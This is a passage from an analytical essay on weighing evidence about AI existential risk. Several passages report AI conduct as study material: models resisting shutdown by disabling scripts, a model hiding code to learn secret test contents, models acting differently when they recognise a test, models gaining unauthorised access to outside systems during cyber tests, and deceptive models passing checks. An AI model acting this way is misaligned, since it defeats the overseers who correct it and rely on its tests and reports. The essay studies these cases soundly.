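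The literal version of the Midas story has held up less well. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and usually understand what a person means by a request. Wesley answered that "the problem isn't them knowing what we meant, it's them caring". This is reasonable, and theorists held versions of this position before language models existed. Still, a sceptic may fairly ask for some credit when a vivid illustration of the danger doesn't describe the systems people built.

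Experiments on resistance to shutdown are the closest test of the step about survival. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had language models work through simple maths problems and warned them that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script to carry on working. OpenAI's o3 did this in most runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and occasionally even with one. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in their tests when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems.

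The theory gave more reason to expect this behaviour in advance, so the result should count in its favour. However, a model might also do it because it followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions, or because it was imitating stories about rebellious machines. If a model without any general tendency to protect itself would behave this way half as often as a model with one, the likelihood ratio is only 2. The ratio would be smaller still for the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, because several further steps would have to happen before disabling a script led to human extinction.

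Forecasts of rapid progress have done well, and AI reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad years before even the forecasting tournament's experts expected. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* warns against reading too much into tests of this kind, because developers can train models on similar tasks and because progress in coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, may not carry over to other work. The olympiad result weakens the case for expecting slow progress, but it is not direct evidence about what goals an AI will have.

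The prediction that AI will rapidly improve itself is harder to score. AgentMa saw no sign of it in May 2026 and pointed out that no company had dismissed its programmers to buy more computing power, which is evidence that AI had not fully replaced them. But AI could greatly speed up research while programmers were still worth their salaries, so a better test would measure how much faster a laboratory makes progress with AI than without it.

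## What counts as evidence about AI systems that have not been built?

Experiments such as the shutdown tests use existing AI systems, while the dispute about existential risk is mostly about far more capable ones. Drawing a conclusion about a future model from a result about a present one requires a *bridging assumption*, a belief about whether a trait will persist, grow or disappear as AI becomes more capable.

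No single bridging assumption works for every trait. Early language models were bad at arithmetic, and this fault largely disappeared as they improved. Cheating on tests has been more persistent. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests.

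### Opposite conclusions from one result

Suppose two engineers, Mara and Jon, are waiting to learn whether a new model lies to its developers in a test. Both think there is a 50% chance that it will, and a 40% chance that a far more capable successor will deceive people. Mara assumes that dishonesty persists, while Jon assumes that developers will train away any dishonesty they can see, and that a clean result would probably mean the model had learned to hide its dishonesty.

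| | Mara | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the successor deceives people, if this model lies | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that the successor deceives people, if this model does not lie | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of seeing a lie, if the successor will deceive people | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of seeing a lie, if it will not | 33% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio of a lie | 2.25 | 0.375 |

Mara and Jon agree completely about the present model, and both think there is a 40% chance that its successor will deceive people. After the present model lies, Mara raises her estimate to 60% and Jon lowers his to 20%.

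Repeating the test would not help. Let *T* mean that the present model has the trait and *F* that the future one will. If the tests are informative about the future model only through what they reveal about the present one, then

P(*F* | data) = P(*T* | data) × P(*F* | *T*) + P(not *T* | data) × P(*F* | not *T*).

Better data can push P(*T* | data) towards 0 or 1, but it doesn't change P(*F* | *T*) or P(*F* | not *T*), which link *T* to *F*. A thousand more tests could make Mara and Jon certain that the model lies, and their estimates of P(*F* | *T*) would still be 60% and 20%.

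They could look for evidence about the bridge instead. If they listed faults that developers had found in earlier models and checked which ones recurred in later ones, they would learn how often faults persist. This would help them predict the next model. To apply the result to an AI that outperforms everyone, they would also have to assume that the later steps will be like the earlier ones, and Mara and Jon might disagree about that too.

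### Would very fast growth be a good sign?

In an adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues found that ten of the 22 forecasters thought very fast economic growth would make an AI catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The sceptics and the concerned participants were each divided on the question.

Each answer has sensible reasons behind it. An economy could probably grow that fast only if AI did most of the work, including research, so a boom would be a sign that AI had become very powerful and that people depended on it. A boom would also leave less time to test each system before the next one arrived.

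On the other hand, businesses probably wouldn't keep buying AI that didn't do what they wanted, so a boom would suggest that engineers had made AI fairly reliable. Rich societies can also spend more on protecting themselves. A catastrophe would end the growth, so a long boom would show that humanity had already survived some years of powerful AI.

A person might also think that economic growth is not evidence for or against AI risk. If a badly designed AI would cooperate until it was strong enough to take over, the economy would boom at first whether or not the AI was safe.

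More accurate economic statistics would not resolve the forecasters' disagreement about what an economic boom would imply for AI risk. A fuller description of the boom might, since some forecasters may have pictured AI systems that kept disobeying instructions and others systems that worked well. If they still disagreed once the details were fixed, the dispute would be about the inference from the boom to the risk.

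The split also shows that a group's median can hide disagreement among its members. If five members of a group of eleven would raise their estimates after some event, five would lower theirs and one would leave theirs unchanged, the median change is zero, even though ten of the eleven think the event matters.

### Low risk for now

AI companies have begun to publish assessments of how dangerous their own models are. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that as of July 2026 the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through *misalignment* (having aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this judgment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much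 less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Whether a model's harmlessness is evidence about later models depends on why it is harmless. A toddler and an honest adult are both unlikely to rob a bank, but only the adult is likely to remain so after becoming more capable. If a model is harmless because it is not capable enough to do serious damage, that is almost no evidence that a more capable successor will be harmless.

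Jurkovic and colleagues also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Suppose such methods would give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. The verdict then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 in favour of low risk, so it should do little to reassure anyone who did not already think the risk was low.

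Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models in harmful ways, details of how it had trained the models in question, and direct tests of their behaviour. It said some of this evidence showed only that the problem was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so its stronger conclusion depends on how the different kinds of evidence combine.

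Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a misaligned model would pass each of four independent checks a third of the time. It would pass all four only once in 81 attempts. But if there is also a 10% chance that the model can hide its misalignment well enough to pass every check, its chance of passing all four rises to about 11%. Adding more checks of the same kind could never bring this below 10%.

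Anthropic itself lists some of the weak points, including the possibility that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. This possibility weakens the inference from existing evidence to systems that have not been built, especially the argument from earlier models, because a sudden change would make them a poor guide to the next one.

The claim that capabilities are limited is also becoming harder to check. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and the results seemed in line with the existing trend. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues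 (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved quickly.

Better data could settle much of the dispute about present models. Harder tasks would show more clearly what these models can't do. Access to confidential material also helps. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the METR reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who had been more optimistic hadn't seen those examples.

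Even good access to private data can leave researchers uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to put it together. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but suggested they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Sceptics and people worried about AI risk can therefore both cite the review accurately in support of their views.

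### When a model knows it is in a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new models, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests.

A well-behaved model will pass a test, but so will a badly behaved one that knows it is in a test and has a reason to look good. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes. A misaligned model recognises a test with probability *r* and then behaves well. When it doesn't recognise the test, it misbehaves with probability *m*. A pass then favours good behaviour by a likelihood ratio of

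1 / (1 − *m*(1 − *r*)).

If *m* is 0.8, the value of a pass falls quickly as the model gets better at spotting tests:

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.09 |
| 100% | 1 |

Whether more tests make up for this depends on whether the model recognises all of them. If a misaligned model fails to recognise one test in ten, at random, then passing 50 tests gives a likelihood ratio of about 65. If it recognises every test, passing a million of them gives a ratio of 1. Two people can therefore agree on every score and disagree about whether the scores are evidence, because only one of them thinks that the model still fails to recognise some tests.

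In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that tests become more misleading as models improve and that the challenge also gets harder, so similar scores mean developers are losing ground. He also thought it safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. Someone more optimistic could reply that the model became more capable without behaving noticeably worse, which is also consistent with the scores.

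Researchers can test part of the inference from existing AI systems to unbuilt ones by checking whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

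Across a wider set of similar tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice suspected that it had mostly got better at avoiding obvious traps. Anyone who saw only the scores would reasonably have concluded that it had become much more honest. The work took a couple of days and tested the effect of the extra line on a single task, so it is more a reason to run bigger experiments than a firm result.

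Interpreting a model's test scores requires knowing how awareness of being tested changes its behavior, as well as how often that awareness occurs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The scores are too flattering if models behave better when they know about a test, but they may be too harsh if models treat a test as a game in which nothing is real.

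Experiments that compare the same model with and without cues that it is being tested could largely settle whether today's models behave differently when they recognise a test. A future model might recognise a test from cues that researchers don't know about, and the comparison would then fail. Estimating how likely that is requires a forecast of the future model's abilities.

### Which kinds of evidence to admit

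Some people want to rule out whole categories of evidence about future AI. The strictest standard allows only harm that has already happened. A looser one adds laboratory demonstrations, and the loosest also includes expert judgment and *structural arguments*, which are based on people's incentives and circumstances (for example, that companies racing each other will cut back on testing). Ruling out a category amounts to giving everything in it a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

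Counting only actual harm as evidence is attractive because nobody can dismiss it as speculation, but people still have to interpret it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

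Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had given Congress a milder interpretation. According to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this claim.

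The two interpretations lead to different forecasts. If the models broke in only because they believed the targets were imaginary, the behaviour should disappear once they know the targets are real. If they were willing to cause harm to finish a task, the behaviour could persist in later models and matter more as they become more capable. The transcripts can help decide between these interpretations, for instance by showing whether a model noticed signs that the systems were real and carried on. Better data could settle much of the dispute about why the models acted as they did.

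The strict position also has a problem with extinction, since nobody would be left to use the evidence. Its defenders can watch for smaller harms as warnings, but they have to say which small harms would come before a large one. They need the same kind of assumption if they take the absence of harm so far as reassurance.

Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration took something close to the middle position. They distrusted theory, but would have changed their estimates if real demonstrations of dangerous abilities had confirmed it. Their most important questions for 2030 tended to be about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways, while those of the concerned participants tended to be about progress in alignment research.

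Demonstrations can provide evidence earlier than disasters and do far less harm. Their weakness is that researchers choose the scenarios. A team that tries a thousand situations and publishes the one in which a model attempted blackmail has shown that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. Publishing the number of attempts would largely fix this, but it would not show whether a model's behaviour in an artificial situation predicts what its successors will do in offices and power stations.

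In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research needs evidence beyond test results. Most AI research aims to show that a system can do something, which takes only one success, but safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even under conditions they haven't tried. No finite set of tests can cover every request people might make of a general-purpose system, and testing one to the point of catastrophe would be unethical. Navaie compares the problem to certifying aircraft, where engineers must rule out particular failures and cannot rely on good average performance.

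It is less clear what else should count. Navaie recommends analysing possible failures in advance, attacking systems deliberately, and having outsiders check the results. In a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, he found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, so the finding is rough at best. Still, some disagreements about whether to trust a published experiment may be about something a second laboratory could check in a month.

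Navaie also warns that when a model passes a test, the pass may be evidence of deception. This can be reasonable without making the worry immune to evidence. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a model is safe, 20% that it is clumsily misaligned and 10% that it is deceptive. Suppose also that safe and deceptive models always pass, while clumsy ones pass a fifth of the time. After a pass, the three probabilities become 83%, 5% and 12%. The chance of deception has risen slightly, but the overall chance of misalignment has fallen from 30% to 17%.

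Nobody can reasonably treat both results of a test as bad news. If failing would make a person more confident that a model is misaligned, passing must make them at least slightly less confident. Jon was consistent in taking a lie as a good sign, because he would have taken a clean result as a bad one. A simple way to catch inconsistency is to ask people before a test how each result would change their estimate.

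### Reporting ignorance separately

A single probability does not show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from guesses about what is missing. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends asking experts for more than one number. His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

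Lohn uses *belief* in a technical sense, to mean the strength of the evidence for a claim. *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim from 100%. If three sides of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank, the belief that a star will come up is 1/6, or 17%, because only one side definitely has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, or 67%, because two sides are definitely blank. Someone who has to give a single probability might answer 33%, because a third of the visible sides have stars. The gap between 17% and 67% represents ignorance about the three hidden sides, and it would disappear if someone looked at them.

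Lohn applies this to AI by dividing an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C* and plausibility is *C* + *I*. He calculates probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out. He then shows that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, whose initial medians were 0.1% and 25%, could in principle have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe:

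| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability, leaving ignorance out | 0.1% | 25% |
| Probability, splitting ignorance equally | 25.05% | 49.95% |

With these numbers, the groups would agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think this happened. Because the groups argued from such different precedents, he expects they differed in how much evidence they had on each side. But nobody asked them the extra questions, though it would have been easy to do so.

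The last row of the table, which is not Lohn's, shows what happens if a person counts half of their ignorance towards catastrophe and half against it, another common way to handle the unknown. The sceptics' probability rises from 0.1% to 25%. Leaving ignorance out assumes that the hidden sides of the die have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones, while splitting it equally assumes that each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not. People need one of these bridging assumptions, or a similar one, to turn belief and plausibility into a probability.

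Combining several experts raises the same difficulty. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are ignorant about the rest, and their evidence is independent, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If both instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. In that same case, Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange results and that none is always best.

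Lohn's questions would still be worth asking, because they could reveal that two people with different probabilities disagree only about how to treat ignorance. But plausibility is easy to misuse. A newly invented danger that nobody has investigated has a plausibility of 100%. Lohn suggests that high plausibility might justify stronger action on AI, but on its own it mostly shows that nobody has found much evidence against the danger.

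Belief and plausibility also don't replace probability when someone has to decide. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%. In Lohn's example, the sceptics' range runs from 0.05% to about 50% and the concerned group's from 0.05% to almost 100%. Both ranges include 1%, so neither group could decide without assuming something about the sides of the die it hasn't seen. Testing another current model would reveal one more side, but Mara and Jon could still disagree about whether the unseen sides are likely to resemble it.

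## How much proof should be required, and from whom?

When evidence is this hard to interpret, people often argue about who should supply it. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups in the adversarial collaboration accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, given that humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought it was the claim that humanity would keep surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

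### Which claim is extraordinary?

If an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior, Bayes' rule determines how much evidence it needs. To bring the claim to even odds, the likelihood ratio of the evidence must equal the prior odds against it. Someone whose prior for an AI catastrophe is 0.12% needs a ratio of about 832, while someone at 20% needs a ratio of only 4. Someone who starts out 99% sure of catastrophe could apply the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence just as strictly, and demand a ratio of 99 before giving survival an even chance. All three are following the maxim, but it doesn't help them choose a prior.

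*Beware of non evidence based argumentation* ends by calling existential risk from AI an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. A reader worried about AI can accept that rule but disagree that the claim is extraordinary, so quoting the rule at an opponent mostly repeats one's own prior.

Humanity's long survival supports a low prior for dangers that were present throughout, such as asteroids and volcanoes. No machine smarter than people existed during that time, so how relevant that record is to AI depends on the choice of reference class.

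"AI will kill everyone" and "someone will survive" are exact opposites, so at most one of them can be very improbable. But people often defend a stronger version of the second claim, that humanity will survive and stay in charge. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, a 5% chance that people stay in charge permanently and a 90% chance of something in between. Each side would then be right that the other's claim is extraordinary, but that would not support its own claim.

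### Believing, acting and compelling

People who ask for proof may be deciding what to believe, what to do themselves, or what to make other people do.

Believing something, in the sense of having a credence in it, requires no minimum amount of proof, because even weak evidence should move a credence slightly. Taking a precaution requires a credence above *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the loss it prevents. A person acting alone can use their own costs and losses. Compelling others is different because they bear much of the cost and may not share the credence.

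An engineer who has inspected bridges for thirty years might think a particular bridge has a 30% chance of collapsing this year, but be unable to explain why. The engineer has good reason to take another route. But closing the bridge would burden drivers and shopkeepers because of a hunch that they cannot examine and that the city cannot distinguish from the hunch of someone equally confident and wrong. The city should send inspectors, whose measurements other people can check. The engineer can keep the 30% estimate and still agree that the city should wait for the measurements, provided they come quickly.

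Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, takes a similar position on AI in a 2026 post on *Planned Obsolescence*. Cotra is very worried about existential risk but sympathises with people who want policy to rest on established science. She guesses that looser norms of evidence would be much more likely to lead to vaccine bans and other destructive policies than to well-designed AI regulation. This is a good reason for a worried person to accept a demanding standard, because a government that acts on one group's unproven fears will probably act on other groups' fears too.

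A person's support for a policy to reduce a risk is a poor guide to how likely they think that risk is. For example, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he explained that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction, but does think its risks should be taken seriously, like those of pandemics and nuclear war.

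Some private decisions also impose risks on everybody. If any of ten companies could release a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses this kind of problem and recommends that people adjust their estimates when others disagree. A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they have the same priors, know each other's credences and know that they are all rational. But people who disagree about AI often have very different priors, so they can't use the theorem to work out how far to adjust.

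### The case against using risk estimates in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and think companies may find them useful. They object to their use in policy on grounds of legitimacy, writing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By this standard, an official who restricts the open release of AI models must be able to justify the restriction to the people it disadvantages, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% would not be enough.

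They think a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic using past frequencies, a deductive model or personal judgment.

Past frequencies give good probability estimates for coin tosses and fairly good ones for car accidents, where an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses. They are less reliable for geopolitics, because an event such as a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is far less like anything in the past, and that animal extinctions and industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

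A deductive model can give a probability without past cases. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Estimates of asteroid risk combine modeling with past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while physicists use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and government, and nobody has a comparable model of them. Some researchers assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address loss of control.

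The remaining evidence is people's judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. Most participants gave speculative reasons of the kind anyone might give.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record shows whom to trust. Nobody would believe a forecaster who announced that aliens will land within a year, even one skilled at calling elections. They also argue that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer separate sets of questions. Both know the true probabilities, but one never gives an answer below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate one would score better under a standard logarithmic rule, and around a trillion under the Brier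 score, another common measure.

This last argument proves less than they claim. The numbers are so large because an overall score mixes rare events with common ones, and because the two forecasters answer different questions. A more direct check is to collect 300 unrelated events to which one forecaster gave a 1% chance. If those estimates were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance that none would is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If none happened, that would be fair evidence that the forecaster exaggerates such risks. Smaller risks are harder to check, since the same test for estimates of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 events. Even then, skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

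Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are drawn to the communities that produce them. They add that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards higher estimates. Under these rules, someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 should report the average, 0.34%, even though the middle estimate is only 0.01%. The complaint about selection is reasonable, but the one about scoring is weaker because the average is also the correct number to use when weighing expected losses.

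They conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

### Can a policy do without a number?

Forecasters reply that people have to make judgments about unprecedented events anyway, and that words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different readers. Numbers also make changes in a forecast visible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were printing confident predictions both that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports the use of forecasting for wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute, but it provides little evidence about forecasts of extinction.

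A better argument for using numbers is that they make inconsistencies easier to find. Suppose someone puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out a country, and they would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000 if that happened. Their estimate should already be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, ten times what they said. Nobody could have caught this mistake if they had only called the risk "remote". Still, consistent numbers can be baseless, so this is a reason for people to use them in their own thinking, but not yet for a government to rely on them.

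Another reply is that a government that ignores estimates of the risk still makes a choice that implies one. A restriction that costs $100 billion is worthwhile if it removes more than a 0.1% risk of a $100 trillion loss. A government that rejects it on cost-benefit grounds is assuming that it removes less risk than that, even if no official writes the figure down. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the uncertain risk could also turn out to be high, and that policies should help in that case too. The reader also questioned their confidence that restrictions would probably increase the risk. That claim is a prediction about an unprecedented situation, so it needs the same kind of support as the predictions they reject.

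Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their position does not require a low estimate of the risk. They say the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, much as a jury can acquit someone who is probably guilty. This is coherent, but it is a judgment about how much risk to accept for the sake of liberty, and people who think the risk is 20% will see it as accepting much more danger. The argument also applies mainly to coercive policies, and a government can fund AI safety research without restricting anyone.

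A second reader argued that even a perfect estimate of the risk would not be enough to assess a policy, because one needs to know the risk both with the policy and without it. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be absurd. The comparison is especially difficult for AI, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would look like.

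### Demands for tests and better evidence

In a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the belief that AI threatens human extinction unscientific. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how people would know they were entering a danger zone, and said these questions mostly went unanswered.

The adversarial collaboration, held in the spring of that year, produced many answers about what would change participants' estimates. The median concerned participant would go from 25% to 8% if by 2030 there were a capable language model that never described violence and robust theoretical reasons to think it never would. Several said the theoretical understanding was what would reassure them. The median concerned participant would instead go up to 40% if two major powers had been at war for a year. The median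 sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1.5% if an AI had influenced a democratic election on its own initiative.

These events would only make a catastrophe more or less probable, so none of them would strictly falsify anything. A 20% chance of extinction by 2100 is consistent with either outcome, just as a 20% chance of rain is. If governments could base policy only on claims that a single observation can refute, they would have to ignore flood forecasts too. People can fairly demand an advance list of which observations would change the estimate, and by how much. Many predictions of doom are still too vague to meet that standard.

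Andreessen's own view should meet the same standard. He wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive. If having a goal means persistently working around obstacles to reach a result, people can test his claim, and the models that disabled their shutdown scripts are evidence against it. If having a goal means having an inner desire, there is no agreed test, but then his claim is little reassurance, because a guided missile can hit its target without wanting to.

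*Beware of non evidence based argumentation* instead requires evidence, by which its author means rigorous studies that have withstood criticism and replication, not intuition or anecdote. The author therefore objects to the International AI Safety Report, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may be unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

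In the discussion below the post, one participant replied that people should weigh all the relevant evidence, not exclude some of it as insufficiently scientific. The author answered that without a bar anything would count, and that a creationist could call the existence of life evidence for a designer. But no bar is needed to handle the creationist's argument, because a person can consider it and give it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

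A bar can also exclude a lot of useful information. Suppose five independent studies each have a likelihood ratio of 2, and each is too weak to pass. Excluding them all leaves a credence of 1% unchanged, while multiplying their ratios gives 32 and raises it to 24%. But an enthusiast who mistakenly gives ten worthless arguments a ratio of 2 each will multiply them into a ratio of 1,024. So a bar is most useful where people are bad at weighing weak evidence or have a stake in the answer, and both are common in debates about AI.

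The two also disagreed about what follows when evidence is poor. The participant pointed out that keeping the status quo is a decision too. The author replied that money not spent on AI could go to causes with proven benefits. Another participant suggested a rule of thumb, which is to divide the estimated benefit by 100 when a cause is ten times less certain. Under simple assumptions, one should multiply an estimate by

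σ² / (σ² + *s*²),

where σ measures how much causes really differ in value and *s* measures the typical error in the estimate. If both causes have errors far larger than σ, a tenfold larger error does shrink the estimate about a hundredfold. But if the errors are 0.1σ and σ, the multipliers are 0.99 and 0.5, so the less certain cause loses only about half its estimated value. Poor evidence can justify a large discount, but it doesn't automatically put the proven cause ahead.

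### Scientists, courts and forecasters

Cotra compares science to the courts because both deliberately exclude some useful evidence. A court may disregard a rumour about where the defendant was, even if the rumour makes guilt more probable. Scientists require results that others can reproduce. Her example is Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged.

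Suppose that in 1900 a forecaster starts with a 10% credence in substantial warming and gives Arrhenius's physics a likelihood ratio of 6. That raises the credence to 40%, and the forecaster can start betting at once. Reaching a scientific consensus requires persuading people with different priors. Moving someone from 1% to 95% means turning odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 19 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. A court would dismiss a claim against a coal company for lack of admissible proof that the company had harmed the particular person suing.

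A claim can be "not established" and still have a 40% chance of being true. People are wrong to treat "not established" as "improbable", and they make the opposite mistake when they present a forecaster's 40% as a scientific finding.

Standards of evidence that take longer to meet do more harm when events move quickly. In the case of AI, Cotra thinks there is a serious chance that they will get people killed. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants left or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI. Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time, since they now have real AI agents to study and may be able to use AI to speed up the work.

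The height of a standard often depends on the costs of error. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or 91%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, 50% would do. How strongly a fingerprint supports guilt is the same in both cases. The other standards divide in a similar way:

| Standard | Depends on the costs of error | Does not |
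|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | How much time to spend on a question | The probability reported |
| Scientific consensus | How much support a claim needs before scientists call it established | How probable a result is on each hypothesis |
| Criminal court | How sure a jury must be; partly, which evidence to exclude | How strongly a piece of evidence supports guilt |
| Coercive policy | How large a risk justifies a restriction | How large the risk is; whether people are owed reasons they can check |

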